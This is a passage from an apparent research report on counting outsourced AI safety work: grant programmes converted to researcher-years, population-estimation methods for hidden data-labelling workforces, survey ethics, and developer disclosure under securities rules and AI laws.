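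The fund's growth creates another risk of double counting. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives its 2025 size, £15 million. Adding that figure to the later £27 million and to OpenAI's £5.6 million would produce a total of £47.6 million for a single fund. Projecting the fund forward would also be a mistake. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, although Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* had reported that a second round would open in summer 2026.

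The table lists these programmes together. For the three entries based on money, the low figure assumes that recipients spend half the money on people who cost $250,000 a year each, and the high figure assumes that they spend all of it on people who cost $150,000 a year each.

| Programme | Money or terms | Recipients | Status in October 2026 | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | 5 to 100 grants, from the permitted sizes | Closed to applications since February 2024 | 20 to 67 |
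| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, compute and API credits | Cohort size not stated | Running until 5 February 2027 | 0.41 per full-time fellow |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute | More than 200 since early 2025 | Running; applications for January close on 18 October | About 69, all tracks |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 round | More than $5 million, from developers and philanthropies | 11 organisations | Awarded; remaining money kept for narrow projects | 10 to 33 |
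| Alignment Project, OpenAI's contribution | $7.5 million of a fund of more than £27 million | About a fifth of the money for 60 projects | Awarded; applications closed | 15 to 50 |
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge, 2026 | $250,000 per team, plus credits and prizes | 10 teams | Final stage; winners due in October | About 14, including work on capability |

Only part of the last entry, Amazon's challenge, should count as safety work, because Amazon ranks coding assistants on both how well they complete tasks and how well they resist attack. If half the work concerned safety, the challenge would contribute seven researcher-years.

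The count should exclude other grants from the same funders. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $50 million in grants to non-profits, most of it unrestricted money for community organisations across the United States. The fund does not pay for research on making AI systems safe, but including it at $150,000 per researcher-year would add 333 researcher-years, five times the high estimate for the Fast Grants. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) reports a further $1 million for 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI. Most of these are probably also outside the definition, but an estimator should check the project descriptions.

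### Telling a grant from a purchase of labour

Some research funding resembles a charitable gift, and some is close to hiring a contractor. Each of these conditions strengthens the case for calling the money a purchase: the developer sets the research question, it decides whether the results may be published, and it would otherwise have done the work itself.

The coding rule counts safety work that a developer funds, whether the developer buys the work or gives a grant for it. The distinction matters in a comparison with in-house staff, because bought work may replace a hire, while a grant may support research the developer would never have done itself.

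Whether a university processes an award as a gift or a restricted grant is a first clue to how much the funder directs the research. Amazon Research Awards go to academics in fields from information security to robotics. The University of Washington's *ARA guidance* (2026) tells staff to process them as gifts through the university's fundraising office, whereas Amazon's Nova money is a restricted research grant with detailed conditions. The label can mislead, though, because a professor who hopes for another gift next year may choose a topic to please the donor.

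#### The developer pays

The Nova challenge looks most like a purchase. Amazon sets the task, can demand the teams' source code, and receives a permanent licence to use what they develop. Students need Amazon's written approval before submitting any paper beyond the required technical article. Michael Johnston, who oversees the challenge at Amazon, says in the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026) that he wants "innovations that engineers can actually use". Amazon's engineers or a hired red-team firm could have done at least some of the work.

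Amazon's student tournament can fairly be called outsourcing because Amazon controls the task and further publication, but there are also reasons to call it a grant. The teams choose their methods and keep ownership of their systems, and Amazon publishes their technical articles, which must be detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Amazon could also have found a more direct way to get a secure coding assistant if that were all it wanted.

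Anthropic's fellowship is harder to classify. Fellows are not employees, mostly use public models and outside infrastructure, and aim to publish. They choose and shape their projects, and one purpose of the programme is to train people new to the field. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, which have to fit the company's research priorities. When it launched the pilot, Anthropic said that earlier collaborations with outsiders had helped it make faster progress on those priorities.

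One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic calls this a key component of the protections it introduced for models with more dangerous capabilities. More than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time. It therefore makes sense to treat the fellowship as outsourced labour with a large training element. Fellows who become employees should stop counting as outside labour on the day they join.

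OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is at the other end of the range. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications and helped shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection. It also argues that companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, but have no particular advantage in much theoretical and exploratory work. If so, OpenAI's own staff would probably not have done most of these projects.

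OpenAI has an interest in presenting its grants as an addition to its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the company announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that it had dissolved two internal safety teams. The timing is weak evidence that outsiders are replacing employees, because a five-month programme with mentors and a shared workspace must have taken some time to plan. The fellows also have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they could not take over work that requires it.

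The Fast Grants are harder to classify. OpenAI published a list of preferred topics that overlapped with the work of its own superalignment team, including how weaker models might supervise stronger ones. But applicants wrote the proposals, and many recipients were presumably academics who would have continued related research without OpenAI's money. The grants may have changed what these researchers studied more than they increased the number of people doing research. The conversion formula calculates only the labour a grant pays for, so it can't show how much labour the grant adds.

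#### A philanthropy pays and a developer's employee supervises

Philanthropies also fund safety research directly. Schmidt Sciences, for example, committed $10 million to 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). If nobody at a developer is involved, there is little reason to call such research outsourced, even if companies later use the results.

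The question is harder when a developer's employee supervises the project, because the supervisor often suggests the topic and may steer the work towards a problem the company wants solved. In the year before its fellowship began, Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. If a charity paid some of those people, Anthropic got help with its own priorities while paying for little more than its employees' time. Without the collaborators, those employees might have done the research themselves, but more slowly.

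But the company has no contract with the researcher in this arrangement and usually cannot prevent publication. Industry scientists have long helped supervise doctoral students, and few people would call those students outsourced workers. The supervisor may also be acting out of personal interest, without instruction from the employer. On balance, these researchers should not count as outsourced in a comparison with in-house staff, though they still belong in a broad count.

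#### The developer gives only credits or access

Developers can also support research in kind, by giving away computing time, API credits or early access to a model. The formula yields zero researcher-years for this support, because none of it pays a salary. Converting credits at their list price would be worse, because $10,000 in credits might last one student a year or a large group a week, and probably costs the developer less than $10,000 to provide.

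When a grant provides only free credits, the estimator has to get the hours worked from the researchers. If two people spend three months full time testing a model with free credits, they contribute half a researcher-year whether the credits were worth $1,000 or $100,000. When a grant includes both money and credits, as many Alignment Project awards may, the estimator should convert only the money, because converting the credits too would overstate the number of researcher-years.

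Whether credits amount to outsourcing depends mainly on what the developer asks for in return. A developer that gives a university group early access to test a particular safeguard before launch has set the question, and may also restrict what the group can publish. This is close to contracting out the test in exchange for access. If the developer instead gives credits to anyone with a reasonable proposal and lets them publish freely, the support is more like a discount for researchers. The middle definition includes both arrangements when the work concerns safety, but only the first is likely to replace any in-house labour.

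## Sampling methods for workers who appear in no record

Some contract workers do not appear in a vendor's accounts or a developer's system cards, and official statistics often miss them as well. Labour force surveys focus on a person's main job, so they can miss side work such as the online tasks a French nurse did during her breaks. Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli point out in *Counting 'micro-workers'* (2020) that some people do not recognise short, game-like tasks as work, and that many earn too little from them to appear in tax records.

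A random sample would solve the problem, but it requires a list of workers to draw from. According to Pew Research Center, researchers can't get one for Amazon Mechanical Turk because workers' contact details are confidential. Ecologists counting fish and epidemiologists counting drug users also lack such lists, and have developed ways to estimate a population from partial evidence. To use these methods, researchers must first define the population, for example everyone who rated chatbot answers for a particular vendor in a particular month.

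### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a population's size from the overlap between two incomplete lists. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If 8% of a later catch carry marks, the marked fish are probably about 8% of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for people. Suppose an estimator finds n₁ workers through professional profiles and n₂ through a survey, with m people on both lists. If N is the unknown total, the profile list contains a share n₁/N of all workers. If being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other, the same share of survey respondents should have profiles:

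m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 400 people found through profiles, 300 through the survey and 24 on both lists:

400 × 300 ÷ 24 = 5,000 workers

The estimator has found only 676 different people (400 + 300 − 24), so the other 4,324 are inferred. The simple formula tends to give too high a result when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all if the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction reduces this bias:

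N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 401 × 301 ÷ 25 − 1 = 4,827

The usual 95% confidence interval for this figure is about 3,100 to 6,500. It accounts only for chance in who appeared on the lists, so the true uncertainty is greater if the method's assumptions are wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people appear on both lists. If the same 700 entries contained 48 matches instead of 24, the simple estimate would halve to 2,500, and Chapman's would fall to 2,462.

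### How vendor work breaks the assumptions

Capture-recapture assumes that the population stays the same while the researcher compiles the lists. Vendor projects can end within weeks, so people on the profile list may have left before the survey begins. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, estimated that 26% of the workers available to a typical laboratory left each quarter. If new workers replaced 26% of a true workforce of 5,000 between the two lists, the expected overlap would fall from 24 to about 18 and the estimate would rise to 6,757. Compiling both lists for the same month reduces this error. People often leave a finished job on their profiles, so old profiles need particular care.

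The lists also have to be independent. If the researcher advertises the survey on a professional networking site, people with profiles there are more likely to see it. If they are twice as likely as other workers to respond and the true total is 5,000, about 44 people would appear on both lists and the estimate would be only 2,700. The estimate can also be too high, because a worker who displays a vendor's name to attract employers may avoid a survey about working conditions. If people with profiles were half as likely as other workers to respond, the estimate would be 9,600.

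A related assumption is that everyone has the same chance of being found. Confidentiality terms make this unlikely, because some workers leave the vendor off their profiles and refuse surveys, while others talk openly. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, derived a correction for unequal chances:

true population = simple estimate × (1 + Var(a) ÷ E(a)²)

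Here a is a worker's tendency to appear on a list, E(a) is its average and Var(a) its variance. Suppose a fifth of workers are five times as likely as the rest to appear on each list. The correction factor is then 1.79, which raises the estimate from 5,000 to about 8,950. The simple formula underestimates the population because the easily found workers appear on both lists so often. The corrected estimate still leaves out workers who would never appear on either list, since no formula can recover them.

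Finally, the researcher has to recognise the same person on both lists, which is hard when a worker has several accounts or uses a nickname. Missing six of the 24 matches would raise the estimate to 6,667, while adding six false matches would lower it to 4,000.

An estimator who adds up separate totals for each vendor will also count workers more than once if they use several vendors. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) found that the platform their respondents had used most was UHRS. Workers reach this Microsoft system through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. Someone registered with all three could be doing the same kind of task on UHRS through each, and would count three times in the sum.

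A third list helps test the result. If profiles and the survey give an estimate of 5,000 workers, but profiles and the membership of a workers' forum give 2,000, at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, because the same secretive workers may be missing from all three lists.

### Other ways to reach a hidden workforce

#### The multiplier method

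The multiplier method combines one reliable count with one survey question:

N = number of people in a record ÷ share of the workforce who say they are in it

Suppose a public notice shows that a vendor laid off 300 raters, and 15% of a sample of people who worked there just before the layoffs say they were laid off. The workforce before the layoffs was then 300 ÷ 0.15 = 2,000. The notice and the survey question must cover the same vendor, job and dates.

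The main bias arises when people in the record are more or less likely than others to answer the survey. Dismissed workers may have less to lose by speaking. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey of data workers, mostly in Kenya, 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed. If dismissed raters in the example were twice as likely to respond as those who kept their jobs, they would make up 26% of the sample and the estimate would fall to 1,150.

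#### Network scale-up

Network scale-up does not require finding any of the workers. Researchers ask a random sample of the general public how many people they know who do the work:

N = total population × (workers known to respondents ÷ all people known to respondents)

Respondents can't reliably say how many people they know in total, so researchers ask how many people they know in groups of known size. If nurses make up 1% of a country's population and the average respondent knows three, the average respondent probably knows about 300 people. In a country of 50 million, 2,000 respondents would then know 600,000 people, counting each person once for every respondent who knows them. If they report knowing 60 raters, counted the same way, the estimated number of raters in the country is 50 million × 60 ÷ 600,000 = 5,000.

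The main source of bias is that people often don't know what their acquaintances do for money, especially when the work is secret. If only one in four of a rater's acquaintances knew about the work, the true number would be four times the estimate, or 20,000. Researchers can ask a group of raters how many of their acquaintances know and correct the estimate accordingly, but the most secretive raters are the least likely to answer. The method is better suited to counting a whole country's data workers than a small specialism such as biosecurity testing, which a sample of 2,000 people might never mention.

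#### Respondent-driven sampling

Respondent-driven sampling recruits workers through their own contacts. The researcher interviews a few workers, called seeds, and gives each a small number of coded coupons to pass on to colleagues. The researcher then interviews the people who bring in a coupon and gives them coupons of their own. Workers are paid both for answering and for recruiting. After several rounds, the sample should depend less on the choice of seeds.

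People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the researcher gives each respondent a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of eligible workers the person knows:

share with a characteristic = sum of 1/d for respondents who have it ÷ sum of 1/d for all respondents

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents do safety work and each knows 30 other raters, while the other 40 do none and each knows 10. The unweighted share doing safety work is 60%, but the weighted share is (60 ÷ 30) ÷ (60 ÷ 30 + 40 ÷ 10), or 33%.

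This makes the method more useful for estimating the proportion of raters who do safety work, or the share of their hours spent on it, than for counting them. To get a total, the researcher has to combine it with another method, for example by using the weighted share in the multiplier formula.

The main bias comes from who knows whom. People tend to recruit others on their own project, and someone who works alone at home and knows no colleagues can't receive a coupon. Online groups can help connect these workers. One Egyptian worker interviewed by Raymond and colleagues had started a Facebook group for UHRS workers and ran about 20 groups, but other interviewees described platforms banning or limiting contact between workers.

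### Studies that have counted online workers

#### France

In 2018, Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli tried to count French micro-workers, people who do very short paid tasks online, such as labelling images. They paid workers on the French platform Foule Factory to answer a questionnaire in two waves, which produced 505 and 492 usable responses. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the 89 people who answered both times gave an estimate of 2,792 workers, compared with the 50,000 the platform advertised.

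The waves were close together and the platform had closed its registrations, so turnover was probably small. Unequal activity was a bigger problem. In the month before the survey, 62% of respondents had done three tasks or fewer, and 17% had done more than six. Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli tried two corrections in an earlier version of the study, *How many people microwork in France?* (2019). Using respondents' own reports of their activity raised the estimate to 6,531, and using an activity pattern from Mechanical Turk raised it to 34,166.

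The lower correction is more credible. It is close to a web-traffic company's figure of 6,958 average monthly visitors to the platform's pages for workers. The pattern borrowed from Mechanical Turk implies that only about 27 people would have answered both waves, but 89 did. The 2020 version of the study omits both corrected figures and notes that two waves are too few to show how much activity varies.

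Capture-recapture on one platform could not give a national total, so the researchers used web traffic for seven platforms. They found about 63,000 monthly visitors from France. They also estimated registrations, assuming that French people made up the same share of a platform's registered users as of its visitors. Ferpection, for instance, had 50,000 registered users and 29% of its visitors were French, so they estimated about 14,500 French registrations. The total for all seven platforms was about 319,000.

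In the questionnaire, 16.6% of respondents used more than one platform, and the average was 1.27 platforms per person. To correct for double counting, the researchers reduced both totals by 16.6%, which gave 52,337 monthly workers and 266,126 registered ones. Dividing by 1.27, the number of times the average person appears in the totals, would be more accurate and would give about 49,400 and 251,000. The difference matters little because the published figures are rounded to about 50,000 and 260,000. A greater weakness is that the correction relies on answers from a single platform's users.

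Tubaro and colleagues also speculated that about 15,000 people were "very active". They took the ratio at Foule Factory, 2,792 to 50,000, and applied it to all registrations. They warned against adding the three figures or treating each as part of the next, because the figures came from different methods.

When other works repeat an estimate, they can drop the distinction between registered and active workers. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that France had 23 data-work platforms in 2019, "with participation of around 260,000 workers" who do tasks. The original study estimated that 260,000 people were registered on seven platforms, and many of them did little or no work.

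#### Amazon Mechanical Turk

From March 2015 to July 2017, Difallah and colleagues posted a 30-second survey on Mechanical Turk every 15 minutes. They paid five cents a response and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

Comparing two of the months shows the simple method at work. In April 2015, 2,812 people answered, and in June 2,828 did, with 593 answering in both months. The formula gives 13,410 workers. When Difallah and colleagues compared months further apart, the estimates rose, because some workers had left in between. They corrected for this by multiplying the simple estimate by the share of workers expected to remain:

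N = e^(−λt) × n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here t is the number of days between the samples and λ is the rate at which workers leave. They estimated that half the workforce left every 404 days, and their corrected population estimate averaged about 12,000.

This still assumed that all workers were equally likely to answer. If that were true, most people would have answered in roughly a quarter of the months. Instead, far too many answered only once and an unusually large number answered again and again. Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the number of times each person had responded. The curve implied that 77.93% of workers had never answered at all:

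39,461 ÷ (1 − 0.7793) = about 178,800 workers

Most people in that total never took the survey, so the total depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A method without that assumption gave a lower bound of 97,579, and a third model gave 125,000 to 130,000. All three results support a population far above 12,000, though they don't establish an exact number.

The 178,800 also includes everyone available at some point over 28 months. If half the workers left every 404 days and others replaced them, only about 72,000 would have been available at one time. Difallah and colleagues estimate that 2,450 workers are active at any given moment. This figure is better read as the expected number of monthly respondents, because their model uses each worker's chance of answering the survey in a given month. It is close to the numbers who answered in April and June 2015.

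Stewart and colleagues had reached a much lower total using seven university laboratories' records of 33,408 people and 114,460 completed sessions. They estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter, and that all seven together could reach about 11,800. Leaving out the most frequent participants raised the combined estimate only to 12,400, which they took as a sign that unequal participation had little effect. Difallah and colleagues disagreed because the remaining workers can still differ greatly in how often they take part.

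The objection is sound for a count of everyone on Mechanical Turk, but Stewart and colleagues were estimating how many people a laboratory could recruit, which depended on how it recruited. Their estimates rose from 3,400 for the smallest batches of tasks to 11,400 for the largest. Similarly, a survey posted as a task on a rating platform would best count raters who take surveys, and could miss those busy with better-paid projects.

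#### The world total

Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, looked for every sizeable platform where people find and deliver paid work online. They listed 351 and found the number of registered workers for 162 of them, which came to 140 million. For the others, they used a machine-learning model to predict registrations from measures of a website's popularity, such as search traffic. This added 23 million, bringing the total to 163 million profiles.

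Kässi and colleagues estimated that far fewer people, 19 million, had worked at least once, and that 5 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. They called the 5 million "full-time" workers, although someone could meet either condition with a few weeks' work over several years. The evidence for both figures is thin because only seven platforms revealed how many people had ever worked, and only six how many had met the higher threshold.

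The paper then adjusts for people with several accounts. Surveys suggested that the average worker used 1.83 platforms, so it divides by 1.83 to get about 10 million people who had ever worked and 2.7 million who had met the higher threshold. Because some accounts have more than one user, the paper's method was also to multiply by 1.21, which would give about 12.6 million and 3.3 million. The paper instead reports 8.5 million and 2.3 million, which result from dividing by 1.21, even though it describes them as increases, so the unadjusted figures are safer to cite.

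None of these totals is a count of AI workers. They include freelance designers and programmers and leave out people employed by outsourcing firms, such as many of the raters and moderators who work on AI systems.

### What counts as an active worker

The three populations show how much the definition of a worker affects the result.

| Population | Widest count | Intermediate count | Narrowest count |
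|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-workers in France, 2018 | 260,000 registered | 50,000 online at least monthly | 15,000 "very active" |
| Mechanical Turk | 500,000 registered, according to Amazon | 178,800 available at some point in 28 months | 2,450 expected to answer a survey in a month |
| Online freelancers worldwide, 2020 | 163 million profiles | 19 million who had ever worked | 5 million with ten projects or $1,000 |

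The widest count is 17 times the narrowest for France, 33 times for the world and about 200 times for Mechanical Turk. Vendors' own figures vary similarly. Mercor, for example, has a network of five million but 30,000 paid contractors. A count of outsourced safety work could reasonably define an active worker as someone paid for at least one hour of qualifying work during the year. The survey should also ask about hours, since even this definition includes people who did very little.

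Respondents to the Egyptian survey averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms. If the 5,000 workers in the capture-recapture example worked those hours all year, they would make up 5,000 × 12.3 × 52 ÷ 2,000, or about 1,600 FTE. If 5% of that were safety work, it would be 80 safety FTE. The Egyptian figure is only a stand-in for raters' hours, because Raymond and colleagues also included tasks such as liking videos to make them look popular.

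### Mapping the supply chain

Researchers can also identify firms first and then the people they employ. Between August 2024 and March 2025, Pidoux and colleagues, a group of academics and members of the African Content Moderators Union, mapped companies that supply content moderation and data labelling in Africa. They searched company websites for offices, clients and staff numbers. Union members knew which firms had changed their names and which described themselves as call centres while also doing data work.

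The map includes 17 firms. Ten had active operations in Africa, covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Others, such as Sigma AI and Toloka AI, hired African workers remotely without opening local offices. Researchers can use a map like this to count firms and locations, trace some of the links between suppliers and clients, decide where to look for workers, and choose which company names to put in a questionnaire.

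Pidoux and colleagues list company sizes, but these can't be used to count the workers. The list gives 3,047,956 for Africashore, 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya. The Africashore figure is almost certainly an error, because it would make the company larger than Walmart, the world's biggest private employer. The other two look like worldwide totals for the parent companies. Even a correct staff total would include people who answer customers' calls, and some workers contracted as customer service representatives also label data and moderate content.

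The map is also incomplete, since respondents to the accompanying survey named Upwork and Remotasks, which weren't on it. Similarly, respondents in Egypt added 11 platforms to the 11 that the researchers had identified as the main ones. Asking workers where else they have worked is therefore an easy way to find missing firms, though it doesn't show how many people each one employs.

### Surveying people bound to secrecy

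Workers can lose income by taking part in research. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisal for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. One Egyptian worker described a ban after people complained collectively about a pay cut. A vendor can stop offering someone tasks without going to court, regardless of what the agreements legally forbid.

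Researchers can reduce the risk that workers breach a confidentiality agreement by asking for less information. To estimate safety work, they need only the hours each person worked and the share of tasks that concerned harm. They don't need prompts, screenshots or project names, and can often do without the client's name. Consent forms should explain that answering may still breach an agreement, even if the researcher promises anonymity.

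Posting a questionnaire as a paid task worked well for studies of Mechanical Turk and Foule Factory, but it lets the platform see who took part, so it is a poor way to ask about secret projects or complaints against the platform. Pidoux and colleagues had the union send out the link instead. This gave workers a contact they had more reason to trust, but probably brought in more people who knew the union or shared its concerns.

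Anonymity conflicts with capture-recapture, which requires matching people across lists. As a compromise, someone outside the research team can use a secret key to turn names or email addresses into codes. The researchers can then match the codes without seeing the names, and the outsider destroys the key afterwards. Data collected from public profiles needs similar protection, because a list of people who named a confidential client would make it easy for a vendor to find them.

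In respondent-driven sampling, a worker who passes a coupon to a colleague may learn that the colleague took part. Paying people to recruit can also lead them to pressure co-workers. Small payments limit this, but researchers still owe respondents fair pay for their time. The median rate in the laboratory studies that Stewart and colleagues examined was $5.54 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, although the recorded times may have made the rate look too low.

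Pidoux and colleagues made every question optional to protect respondents, so only 58 of the 81 answered the one about pay. The researchers suggest that future surveys require answers to core questions and keep sensitive ones optional. A survey counting safety work could require hours and type of task and leave employer and location optional. Even then, if only one Swahili-speaking rater on a project responds, a table broken down by language and project would identify that person, so small groups like this should be merged before publication.

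## What developers disclose about outside workers, and what the law requires

Surveys to estimate the number of outside workers would matter less if developers published their own counts. Developers know which firms they pay, and vendors that pay by the hour have timesheets. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union let developers describe outside testing without reporting how many people did it or for how long. American securities rules require a count of employees but not of contract workers. EU law has required large social media platforms to report their content moderators since 2023, and this is the best working model for disclosure.

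### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each a question with a standard for a satisfactory answer. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, including data and labour, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

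The 13 companies scored 40.69 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and it fell partly because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a low score may partly mean that a company didn't want to take part.

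Five of the indicators bear directly on outside labour.

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | What a count would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| New human-generated data sources | The five largest sources, by volume, of new data that people made for the model | Smaller sources; number of workers |
| Instructions for data generation | The developer's instructions for each of those sources | Time spent on each kind of task |
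| Data laborer practices | How the workers behind those sources are paid, where they are, and what labour protections they have | Number of workers; hours |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | The outside organisations that evaluated the model before release | Number of testers; hours |
| External risk evaluation | The parties under contract to evaluate the model's risks | Number of testers; hours; fees |

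A company could satisfy all five definitions without giving any headcounts, but its answers would still improve an estimate. Real pay rates could replace the guess that can double or halve the result for Mercor, and the instructions would help estimate what share of the work is safety work. Comparing the two lists of evaluators would show which organisations tested a model without a contract, something the GPT-6 Astra system card leaves unclear.

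The limit of five sources could hide safety work in particular, because data on dangerous requests may be a small part of what a developer buys, and a ranking by volume could leave out the vendor that supplies it. The indicators on human-generated data also cover only data for "building the model". If the researchers accepted Google's claim that GlobalLogic's ratings don't directly affect its models, Google could leave out about 1,800 raters and still answer correctly.

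A company can also earn credit for reporting that it uses no such labour. Several did so in 2024, clarifying that no human labour went into creating their training data. Without such a report, an estimator can't tell a developer that has no raters from one that doesn't disclose them.

The companies that probably have the largest outside workforces disclose the least. Stanford CRFM found that companies generally score poorly on its 12 data acquisition indicators, three of which cover human-generated data. Four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. The others include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all customers of Mercor.

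Developers disclose more about evaluation in general, but Wan and colleagues found that only some let third parties test a model before release. Anthropic, the more open of the two companies, satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did. One of the two it missed was running a public bug bounty that covers the model, which leaves a gap in the record of outside testers.

### What investors learn

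A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company is liable for misleading statements in the filing, so the filing is a more reliable source than a press release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November.

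Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation S-K has required companies to describe their "human capital resources" in their filings, including the number of people they employ, to the extent that this is material to understanding the business. The rule does not require a number for contractors or for a supplier's staff. In 2023, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies also report how many of their workers are full-time, part-time or contingent, meaning temporary or on contract. Those figures would probably still miss most raters, because they work for a vendor rather than the developer.

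Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes this figure as part of the company's pitch to investors as a highly productive organisation. Outside workers help to earn that revenue but don't count as employees, so a developer that replaced some of its staff with a vendor's workers would report higher revenue per employee even if the same amount of labour went into its models.

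Even large payments to vendors would be hard to see in accounts dominated by computing costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists three main groups of costs for Anthropic: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Payments for ratings and evaluations would most naturally fall under research and development. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, all the model developers that used Mercor paid it a total of about $559 million, less than a tenth as much.

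Long-term commitments are also a poor guide to how much rating work a developer buys. Mint reports that Anthropic's total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom as parties to large contracts. None of these is a rating vendor or an evaluation firm. We would expect this even if Anthropic bought a lot of rating, because a developer can often stop a rating project within days and so owes little in advance. SEC rules also let a company leave ordinary supply contracts out of its filing unless its business depends heavily on them.

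Investors got some missing numbers by noticing blanks. The table of contractual obligations was empty through five confidential amendments and in the October filing that followed, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The November amendment supplied a total of $895.4 billion. A company can leave out a figure that belongs in no table without drawing attention to it, because there is no blank to notice.

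When a developer belongs to a larger corporate group, even the number of employees may be of little use. SpaceX owns xAI, and the SEC's rule doesn't require a separate headcount for each business, so one total for the group could combine rocket engineers with AI researchers. xAI has also employed many of its annotators directly, and laid off about 500 of them in September 2025. A headcount would include these annotators, but another developer might get the same work from a vendor, so the outside workforce needs to be compared with the inside one.

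For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new American accounting standard will require listed companies to disclose how much employee pay each main expense line contains. An analyst could then subtract employee pay and depreciation from research and development costs to get an upper limit on payments to outside workers. This limit would usually be far too high because it would also include the cost of rented computing.

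A vendor's filings can be more informative than the developer's. Appen, which is listed in Australia, told investors in January 2024 that Google was ending its contract, which had brought in $82.8 million the previous year. The estimates for Mercor and Scale AI, by contrast, do not show revenue from any single developer. Appen disclosed its figure because losing the contract mattered to its shareholders, and a vendor whose contract continues has less reason to disclose one. American accounting rules require a company to report when one customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

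### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained and selected their data. Makers of the most capable models must also document adversarial testing by their own staff or by outsiders. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's documentation form includes the "methods and resources used to annotate data". This could prompt a developer to report its raters, but the form has no field for their number, and the information is for regulators.

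The Code goes further on evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as a new model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any evaluators' reports that confidentiality allows and a description of the access and other resources the evaluators received. A developer might list staff and working days among those resources, or might write only that the evaluators had "adequate time". In the second case, an official who wanted to add up the labour would have to ask for more detail, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

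California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not define "extent", so a list of organisations would be a reasonable answer, and a sentence stating that outside experts tested the model for biological risks might be too. Because the requirement covers only catastrophic risks, it does not apply to ordinary raters. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, since being amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law.

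Two other Californian measures are relevant to outside work, but neither counts the workers. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish descriptions of their training data, including the types of labels in it, but they don't have to say who applied the labels. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a register of AI auditors. The register would help researchers estimating outside work to find evaluation firms and merge duplicate names, but it wouldn't show how many hours those firms worked for each developer.

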